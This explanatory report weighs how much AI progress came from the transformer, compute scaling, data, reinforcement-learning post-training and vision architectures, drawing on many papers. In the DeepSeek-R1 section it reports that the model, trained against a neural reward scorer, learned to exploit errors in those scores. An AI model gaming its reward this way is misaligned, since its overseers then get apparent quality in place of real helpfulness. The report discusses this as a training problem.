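Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about 6, and even that is too high. The researchers also reverted four things at once (activation, position encoding, normalisation and schedule), which produced something close to the transformer of 2017. Based on the separate results, this network should have needed 3.55 times the compute of the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much because the older parts suited one another. The researchers compare the individual tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern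 car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

They did not test mixture of experts, which is hard to run at such a small size. They estimated its gain at a factor of 2 or less, based on other researchers' comparisons.

### The step from the LSTM

The same team then trained LSTMs, 2017-style transformers and modern transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights. All the networks learned from the same web text with the same tokens. For each design, the researchers took the lowest loss available at each level of compute C and fitted the curve

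L − 1.9 = A/C^α

The 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest possible loss on this text. The rest is the reducible loss, which more compute could in principle remove.

| Design | Exponent α | Reducible loss after ten times the compute | Growth of the modern transformer's gain over this design with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 86% | 1.90-fold |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 81% | 1.10-fold |
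| modern transformer | 0.093 | 81% | – |

The last column follows from the exponents. If the old design with compute C matches the new one with compute C/f, their two curves give

A_old/C^α_old = A_new/(C/f)^α_new

and solving for f shows that it grows in proportion to C^(1 − α_old/α_new). For the LSTM that power is 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28, and 10^0.28 is 1.9. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore nearly doubles with every factor of ten in compute, which makes it a scale-dependent improvement.

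In the measurements, the modern transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew as the target loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, of which 3.4 was reducible, and 29 times as much to reach a reducible loss of 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77, and the gap keeps widening with more compute.

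By contrast, the modern transformer and its 2017-style ancestor improve with compute at almost the same rate. The refinements made between them gave only a small improvement at a given amount of compute. This is the best experimental support for the stagnation argument's claim that no later change compares with the step from the LSTM to the transformer.

### Adding up the gains

A change in how developers divide compute between more weights and more data also had a large effect, and it was not a change in architecture. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020, a developer with 100 times the compute would use 29 times the weights and 3.5 times the data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla to show that this rule gives the network too little data. Under their formula, the same developer would use about 8 times the weights and 12.5 times the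 data.

Gundlach and colleagues extended all these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for training budgets in 2023. The step from LSTM to transformer then accounts for a gain of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and the improvements that do not depend on scale for 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,390

The total is 3,360 before rounding. The first version of the paper had 6,930, and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference still has that number.

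The natural logarithms of the three factors are 5.86, 1.31 and 0.96, which add up to 8.13. The step from LSTM to transformer makes up 72% of that sum, the Chinchilla correction 16% and everything else 12%. On this account, most of the gain in efficiency came from architecture, and nearly all of that came from the transformer, invented in 2017. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the combined gain from the three factors. Better data or small, untested improvements could explain the difference, or the older estimate could be too high. But a total gain as low as a factor of 3 is hard to reconcile with the transformer's 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM even in tiny networks.

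The two teams also disagree about the transformer, with Ho and colleagues estimating a gain of 9.6 and the newer paper 352. Much of the difference probably comes from the older equation, in which the transformer's gain is almost the same at every scale (8.4 at 10²² operations and 9.6 at 10²⁵). Any advantage that grew with compute had to be absorbed by other terms in the equation, and because compute was growing every year, it could look like steady progress over time. Ho and colleagues had also tried versions with changing exponents, but those fitted about equally well, so their data could not distinguish between them.

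### One series of models, two rates of progress

Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer each year and changes nothing else. How fast are its methods improving? Take an invented gain of 100 over the LSTM at the start, let it grow 1.9-fold with each factor of ten in compute, and keep the gain over a dense transformer (one that runs all its weights for every token) at 2:

| Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
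|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 100 | 2 |
| 10²¹ | 190 | 2 |
| 10²² | 361 | 2 |

With historical growth in compute, Gundlach and colleagues find that methods improve by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM but do not improve when the same models are measured against the dense transformer.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% is how much worse off the company would be each year if nobody had invented the transformer, and the zero is what its researchers have added since. The second comparison is the one that shows whether invention has slowed, and by that measure there has been much less invention since 2017 than a 22,000-fold gain suggests. Judging whether models will keep improving requires the first figure as well, because an old invention can keep producing gains for as long as compute grows.

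*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains an extreme version of this idea. Economists usually treat capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the extreme version, capability is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only up to the level of compute available. With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A changes nothing, while doubling T raises capability to 400. If this version were correct, the progress that had looked algorithmic would also end when compute stopped growing.

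### How far to trust the extrapolation

The figure of 352 is a projection, because the largest LSTMs in the experiment used roughly 10¹⁷ operations and the 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho doubts that a pattern found in such small networks necessarily holds at that scale. The final runs took three days on eight older graphics chips, so a better-funded laboratory could extend them considerably.

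A small error in the exponents changes the total gain a lot over that distance. The gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's is about 0.026. When Gundlach and colleagues made this gap 25% smaller or larger while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of the total in every case, so the ranking of the causes is much more certain than the estimated total gain of 3,360.

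The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because engineers have spent years learning how to enlarge transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design, trying eight values at each of eleven sizes. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse at every size, and found that dropout, a common safeguard against memorising, did not help. However, they could not tune every setting at every scale, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Something similar happened with the SGD optimiser, which seemed to work badly for transformers until other researchers found settings that removed most of its disadvantage.

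The experiment also puts the transformer at a disadvantage by using passages of only 128 tokens. LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens, so a test on short passages leaves out much of what the transformer does best. Today's models read hundreds of thousands of tokens at a time.

The estimate for mixture of experts may also be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2026, cites two studies in which the gain over dense transformers grows with compute. The gain is a factor of 7 at 10²² operations in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ in the other. Using 7 instead of 2 in the calculation raises the total from 3,360 to about 11,800 and lowers the LSTM-to-transformer step's share from 72% to 63%. The transformer would still be the largest single cause, but at least one later change to the architecture would also have had a large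 effect that grew with scale. Most leading open-weight models now use mixture of experts.

### Data against model recipes

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text and took their estimate of the gain from better data, about threefold, from other people's work. Their revised paper cites a September 2026 experiment that varied both the model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness.

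The experimenters trained networks on all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations for each. They also trained networks with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations to see how the gains changed. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the networks on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvements in data were equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in recipes were equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Using the newest data and recipe together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two factors would suggest. Multiplying separate gains also overstates the combined effect of the transformer's components.

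The experimenters think model research still mattered after 2019, mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As networks grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory. Many of the best-known changes to the transformer, including mixture of experts, sparse attention and the placement of normalisation, removed such obstacles. Small networks don't have these problems, so a test at 10¹⁹ operations doesn't measure the benefit of solving them.

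The advantage of clean data may also shrink as models grow, because a large network has enough capacity to absorb poor text and still learn from the good parts. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm at high compute, where it was best not to filter at all. The advantage also depends on the test, since educational web pages are good preparation for multiple-choice questions but may help less with other tasks. The oldest recipe in the grid was already a transformer, so the 3.7 measures refinements to the design and its training and can't be compared with the 352 for the transformer's invention.

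Ho now thinks that data explain a large part of the progress he once called algorithmic. In the Epoch AI newsletter, he points to the billions of dollars that companies spend on data, and to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation reduces the compute needed to copy good models but does less to explain how the best ones improve.

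### The dispute over a tenfold gain

Based on these experiments, Byrnes (2026) thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have made training less than ten times more compute-efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30% a year. In his widely discussed blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he counts separately better data, the tuning of software to particular chips, and the changes that made long texts practical to process. He considers the long-text changes important but cannot quantify them.

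Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open project by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, software tuning by 2.5 and better data by 8, which multiply to 600. The split is his guess, so it shows only that his account is compatible with the fall in cost.

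The account clashes with what some insiders report. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that such estimates count some of the growth in compute twice. If a company buys more chips, the share of capacity it uses might fall from 60% to 40%, and its engineers might then bring it back to 60%. This recovery would be double-counted if it were treated as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms on top of the growth in compute. Another reader objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, not a seven-year average, and Byrnes softened his wording.

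The most substantial objection in the comments was that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of changes. The commenter listed more than a dozen others from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models, including compressed keys and values, finer-grained experts and a new optimiser, Muon, that is worth about a factor of two by itself. One of the Gundlach team replied that they knew of these changes and considered them important, but had set out to explain progress only up to the middle of 2023. In response, Byrnes raised his own estimate, which had been between three and five, to ten, which shows how uncertain the number is. No comparable experiment yet covers the period since 2023, in which developers replaced most of the self-attention layers in models like Kimi K3.

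The same commenter gave an example where methods seemed to matter a great deal. Gopher, a DeepMind model family from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two families from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of everyday reasoning, even though it followed the older Kaplan rule. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on far more books. Nobody could say which explanation was right, and the same problem affects most comparisons between models from different companies.

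### Compute at the frontier

With enough models, researchers can separate at least some of these influences. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, when the transformer was already standard. It estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, release date, the developer, and factors specific to that model.

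Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the analysis uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a score of p. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute accounts for +2.9, progress shared by the whole field for +0.7, and the difference between the two companies for +0.3. The remainder is negative because GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected for an OpenAI model with its compute.

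Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. Shared progress in methods improved compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period, while the compute used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold. Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The smallest model from a major developer to score 15% needed one-fiftieth as much compute at the end of the period as at the beginning. Efficiency differed by up to a factor of 61 between developers, and commonly by a factor of 41 even between models from the same developer.

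OpenAI has not published the compute behind GPT-4.5, so that figure is an outsider's estimate, but the pattern held when the researchers left such estimates out. Their analysis excluded reasoning models, and therefore most of the gains from reinforcement learning. They did not measure architecture separately, so its effect could be part of the shared progress or of a company's advantage. Even if the shared 7.5-fold gain came entirely from architecture, it would be small compared with the growth in compute.

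Architecture may still have mattered at the frontier, because how much a company gains from its compute depends on the design it trains. With the exponents from the LSTM experiments, 5,000 times the compute would cut a transformer's reducible loss by 55% and an LSTM's by 43%. In a regression on models that are nearly all transformers, the whole improvement shows up as an effect of compute, because the architecture hardly varies among them.

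### What each halving costs

The exponents also show how quickly returns to compute diminish. In the appendix to their revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues define the exponent as the slope of the reducible loss against training compute, for networks that divide their compute as well as possible between weights and data. To halve the reducible loss, a developer must multiply compute by a factor k for which k^−0.093 = 1/2. That gives

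k = 2^(1/0.093) ≈ 1,700

Suppose a transformer has a loss of 2.9, so that 1.0 of it is reducible. With 1,700 times the compute the loss falls to 2.4, and with another 1,700 times it falls to 2.15. The typical probability of the right token rises from 5.5% to 9% in the first step and to just under 12% in the second, against a ceiling of 15%. The two steps together take about 3 million times the original compute. (The much larger cost of halving on Kaplan's curve, a factor of a million, applied to the whole loss and to a curve without a floor.)

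The factor depends heavily on the exponent, which varies with the text and how software splits it into tokens. The Chinchilla researchers found an exponent of 0.154 with other data, and at that value a halving takes 90 times the compute. The LSTM in the same experiments as the transformer had an exponent of 0.067, so a halving takes about 31,000 times the compute.

The transformer has had steeply diminishing returns from the start, and the design it replaced had worse ones, so they are not a sign that the transformer has recently reached its limits. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a halving that requires 1,700 times as much compute takes a little over five years, and the next takes another five. Models can improve at that pace for as long as someone pays for the growth in compute. A better dataset, a new training method or a design that improves faster with added compute would shorten the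 time between halvings.

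## What has post-training added on a fixed architecture?

The efficiency estimates for language models mostly concern pretraining. Post-training then changes the weights of the pretrained network, called the base model, but normally not its operations or connections. Comparing a model before and after post-training therefore holds the architecture constant.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, made from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Guo and colleagues gave the model no worked solutions to imitate. Each training step went as follows:

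1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, under an instruction to reason first and then answer.
2. A program rewarded correct answers, and also rewarded attempts that kept the reasoning between the right markers. It compared mathematical answers with the known result and ran code against tests.
3. For each attempt with reward r, the software computed an advantage, A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation), over the 16 attempts at that problem.
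4. It then adjusted the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and the reward depends only on correctness. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

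Over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives without being shown how. When the researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped.

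This is a direct counterexample to the claim that large advances need new designs, at least if a fivefold rise in accuracy on hard mathematics counts as large. The same base model also became DeepSeek-R1, through a longer process that alternated reinforcement learning with training on example answers:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
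| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Code editing (Aider-Polyglot) | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| General chat, share of comparisons won (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra training did little for mathematics but greatly improved the model's chat responses. Chat was harder to train because no program can check whether an answer is helpful. Guo and colleagues used a second neural network to score answers, and found that with too many training steps the model learned to exploit errors in the scores. They therefore used these scores as a reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

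OpenAI may have gone further with a single base model. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a SemiAnalysis report, that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base model, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. This is an outside firm's account of unpublished models, and other observers suspect that the released o3 started from a smaller network. Kourabi and Patel also credit larger pretraining runs with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google over the same period.

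### Longer reasoning and tools

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. When a model writes out its intermediate steps, each extra token adds another pass through all the layers, and later passes can use the earlier steps. DeepSeek-V3, for example, runs its 61 layers 1,000 times to write a 1,000-token solution. Writing out the steps also widens what a transformer can compute in principle. In practice, it lets the model build on a partial result or detect an error in it.

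Developers can also use extra computation to have a model attempt each question several times. Guo and colleagues had R1-Zero answer each AIME question 16 times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7% without changing the model's weights. Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 6 of 16 attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer appears more than 3 times, the vote succeeds even though most attempts failed. The drawback of both methods is that every question requires the extra computation.

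Teaching a model to use tools doesn't require changing the architecture either. The model writes a command in an agreed format, ordinary software runs it, and the result is returned to the model as more tokens. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but Guo and colleagues expected to fix this in the next version because they thought a suitable training environment would not be hard to build.

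Building such environments has become an industry. Kourabi and Patel describe copies of websites in which a server turns written commands such as click(x, y) into actions and returns the result. Each task includes a test of success, which supplies the reward. A copied site often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. For programming, SWE-rebench started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software and kept 21,336 as tasks. In each task kept, at least one test failed before the programmer's fix, and all the failing tests passed afterwards. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers must build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. A shortage of good tasks could slow this kind of progress even if the architecture is not at fault.

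### What reasoning was worth in compute

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. The estimate is based on the established relation between pretraining compute and test scores. About half of the gain comes from the post-training itself and remains when the model answers without reasoning at length. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

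The estimate covers subjects with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best, so the gain is probably smaller for writing or giving advice. Epoch AI says elsewhere that progress in post-training is poorly measured in general, because companies publish little about the compute they use for it. It also suggests in its newsletter that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, part of the tenfold gain came from the earlier growth in pretraining, which produced base models good enough to benefit.

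Reasoning training was also cheap at first. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. This advantage cannot last, because each tripling costs three times as much as the one before. After four triplings, post-training costs $162 million, and a fifth adds $324 million. Further gains from reinforcement learning would then need budgets like those of pretraining, and a slowdown at that point would come from the cost of compute.

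### Does reinforcement learning only draw out what was there?

The most serious objection to counting these gains is that the base model could already solve the problems and reinforcement learning only made it do so more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

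A base model might solve each of two test problems in 2% of its attempts, then after reinforcement learning solve one in 90% of attempts and the other never. Its average score on a single attempt would rise from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would have a 99% chance of solving each one, while the trained model would still solve only one of the two.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models' successes were not just lucky guesses, since 24 of the 25 hardest elementary problems that one base model solved had at least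 one attempt with sound reasoning.

Critics replied that checking only the final answer is still too weak a test, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed a version of pass@k that also checks the reasoning. But the dispute depended mostly on finding problems that a base model never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted puzzles from an old computer game about factories and invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

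Ordinary reinforcement learning failed there too, because when all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Sun and colleagues first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole family of problems. Reinforcement learning had added an ability that the base model did not show, without changing the architecture, although it needed a carefully designed reward to get started.

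*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues pretrained small transformers on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems within that range. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, did improve pass@128, and the improvement carried over to problems with 15 to 20. Pretraining still limited what reinforcement learning could achieve. For problems told in a setting that was rare in pretraining, reinforcement learning worked if 1% of the pretraining examples had used that setting, but not if only 0.1% had.

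Standard mathematics tests cover material well within what a modern base model has read, which would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no new abilities. Later experiments on such tests mostly match their result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after brief training, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did add modest reasoning ability. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write 96% of each solution to AIME problems and used the trained model's choice only for the 4% of tokens where the two models' predictions differed. That recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain from training. Forcing the base model to open with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. The 4% figure somewhat understates the trained model's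 influence, since each token it supplies also changes everything the base model writes afterward.

Reinforcement learning has also brought gains on less familiar tasks. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models of two sizes to turn descriptions of programming problems into precise specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Training on thousands of examples, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the larger model's success rate within four attempts from 14.3% to 84.3% on their own test. At both sizes, reinforcement learning improved on training with examples alone. These results do not settle the dispute, because four attempts are too few to show whether the model could already have solved the same problems with more tries.

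Examples can also help a model that has stopped improving. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. When they first had a teacher model write solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability, and repeated this over three rounds, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models, though some of that gain came from the teacher.

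Post-trained models still struggle with problems that require new kinds of strategy. Sun and colleagues' models coped with harder versions and combinations of familiar tasks but failed when a problem needed an unconventional approach. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found accuracy near zero on most mathematics problems that required a different strategy from the one in training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to chain three to five subproblems only if they had already seen examples with two, a result that conflicts with an earlier study.

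Even if the objection were right everywhere, it would not show that progress stagnates on a fixed architecture. A solution that turns up once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is correct, so making it reliable is a practical advance. Much of that advance was still to be made, since the single-attempt scores in Yue and colleagues' comparison of six training methods remained more than 40 points below what the base model could reach with 256 attempts. The limit they describe also comes from the base model's weights, not its architecture. A network with the same architecture, trained on solutions from a stronger model, solved problems that the base model could not, at every number of attempts tested. The objection does matter for forecasts, because if reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing ability, its gains will run out unless pretraining or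 better examples keep adding to that ability.

### The record since late 2025

The leading general models have improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, about twice the score of its own Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

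ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup by November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, so changing the test conditions alone raised its score by about 30 points.

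Because Anthropic and OpenAI have not published these models' designs, the scores cannot show how much came from post-training, pretraining, longer reasoning or new kinds of layer. A steep rise on one test also does not establish that AI as a whole is speeding up, since developers may train for the skills it rewards and scores tend to move fastest in the middle of the scale. But the gains are a problem for the stagnation argument whatever the designs are. Either the models are still essentially the transformer of 2017, and large gains arrived without replacing it, or they are not, and the premise that the basic design has stayed the same is false for the models that matter most.

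## How did transformers come to recognise and generate images?

Transformers were designed for text, and researchers later tested whether they could also handle images. Until 2020, the leading networks for image recognition were convolutional. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, using the same weights at every position. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of its right-hand neighbour turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, where the 1 marks the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, so does the 1. The design therefore builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

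### The Vision Transformer

A team at Google, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, left out nearly all of these assumptions and gave images to an almost standard transformer. Their Vision Transformer works like this:

1. Software cuts a 224 × 224 image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. That gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches, and each patch is a token.
2. A patch consists of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours). The network multiplies them by a learned matrix to get the token's vector, then adds a position vector.
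3. The network puts one extra token in front of the patches. Ordinary transformer layers process the whole sequence, and every token can take in information from every other.
4. A small final network reads the extra token's vector and outputs a probability for each category, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine".

Patches keep the amount of computation in self-attention manageable. With one token per pixel, each layer would make about 2.5 billion comparisons (50,176²), whereas with 196 patches it makes about 38,000. The drawback of large patches is that the network gets fewer, coarser tokens.

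The position vectors identify each patch only by its number, from 1 to 196. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried giving the network each patch's row and column, but this did not help. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position vectors, so the network had learned the two-dimensional layout from the data.

### Small and large training sets

Learning the layout takes examples, and the Vision Transformer did badly without enough of them. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy on it is the share of test photographs for which the network's first guess is right. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained two sizes of transformer on three sets of labelled images, then trained each briefly on ImageNet:

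| Pretraining images | Accuracy with 86 million weights | Accuracy with 307 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million (JFT-300M, private to Google) | 84.2% | 87.1% |

On the smallest training set, convolutional networks did best, followed by the smaller transformer and then the larger one. On the largest set, the order reversed. The researchers argue that built-in assumptions about images help when examples are scarce, but that with enough examples a network can learn the useful patterns from them.

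When trained on the largest dataset, transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the compute that ResNets needed to reach the same average accuracy on five tests. ResNets are the convolutional networks that introduced the residual connections transformers later adopted. On ImageNet, a transformer reached 87.1% accuracy with 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, while a ResNet needed 3.3 × 10²¹ to reach 87.2%. The largest transformer, with 632 million weights, scored 88.55%.

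*CoAtNet* (2021) showed that combining convolution with self-attention could reduce this need for data. Its hybrid model reached 88.56% accuracy, while the transformer that reached 88.55% had used a training set 23 times as large.

### Modernising the convolutional network

The ResNet was several years old by 2020, and researchers trained it differently from the newer transformers. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked how much of the performance gap came from self-attention. They started with a ResNet-50 and added features of vision transformers one at a time, except self-attention. Their target was Swin-T, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image and uses about as much computation per image as a ResNet-50.

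| Change | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1% |
| Transformer-style training: more passes through the data, newer optimiser, more distortion of the training images | 78.8% |
| Different division of layers between stages | 79.4% |
| Image cut into 4 × 4 patches at the input | 79.5% |
| Separate filters for each channel, and a wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks that expand and then compress each vector | 80.6% |
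| Filters moved to the start of each block and enlarged from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activations and normalisations, and LayerNorm | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 82.0% |
| *Swin-T, for comparison* | *81.3%* |

Training alone accounted for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained. The finished network, ConvNeXt, kept its lead when Liu and colleagues pretrained larger versions on 14 million images. One version scored 87.5%, against 87.3% for a Swin model that used slightly more computation per image, and the largest reached 87.8%. ConvNeXt also matched or beat Swin at locating objects in photographs. When the researchers arranged ConvNeXt's blocks like the layers of a plain Vision Transformer, the two designs scored within 0.2 points of each other at all three sizes.

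Self-attention was therefore not necessary for these scores. But most of ConvNeXt's improvements were choices that transformers had made popular, so the experiment also supports the view that the transformer's overall design is good even when another operation replaces self-attention.

A defender of the transformer could still object that 14 million images is too few to show its strength. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested this with about 4 billion labelled images. They used NFNets, a purely convolutional family from 2021, and left the design unchanged. The loss fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales as compute grew, the same kind of scaling law that transformers follow on text. They compared their best model with published transformers, measuring compute in hours on one core of Google's TPU-v4 chip:

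| Model | Type | Pretraining (core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

An extra technique in the last stage of training raised the NFNet's score to 90.4%. Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that pretrained Vision Transformers beat pretrained convolutional networks in a fair comparison.

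The comparison is imperfect because the transformers learned from 3 billion images instead of 4 billion, their hours on this chip are estimates, and the NFNet's design suits the TPU-v4 better than other chips. The models could also differ more on other tasks than they did on this one test. Still, a large transformer advantage would probably have shown up.

### Merit, scale or convenience?

The transformer did outperform the ResNets of 2020, but better training and other design details can account for much of the difference. Scale explains less of it than its supporters expected. In language, the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run, but on ImageNet a modern convolutional network matched the transformer at the largest compute budget Smith and colleagues tried.

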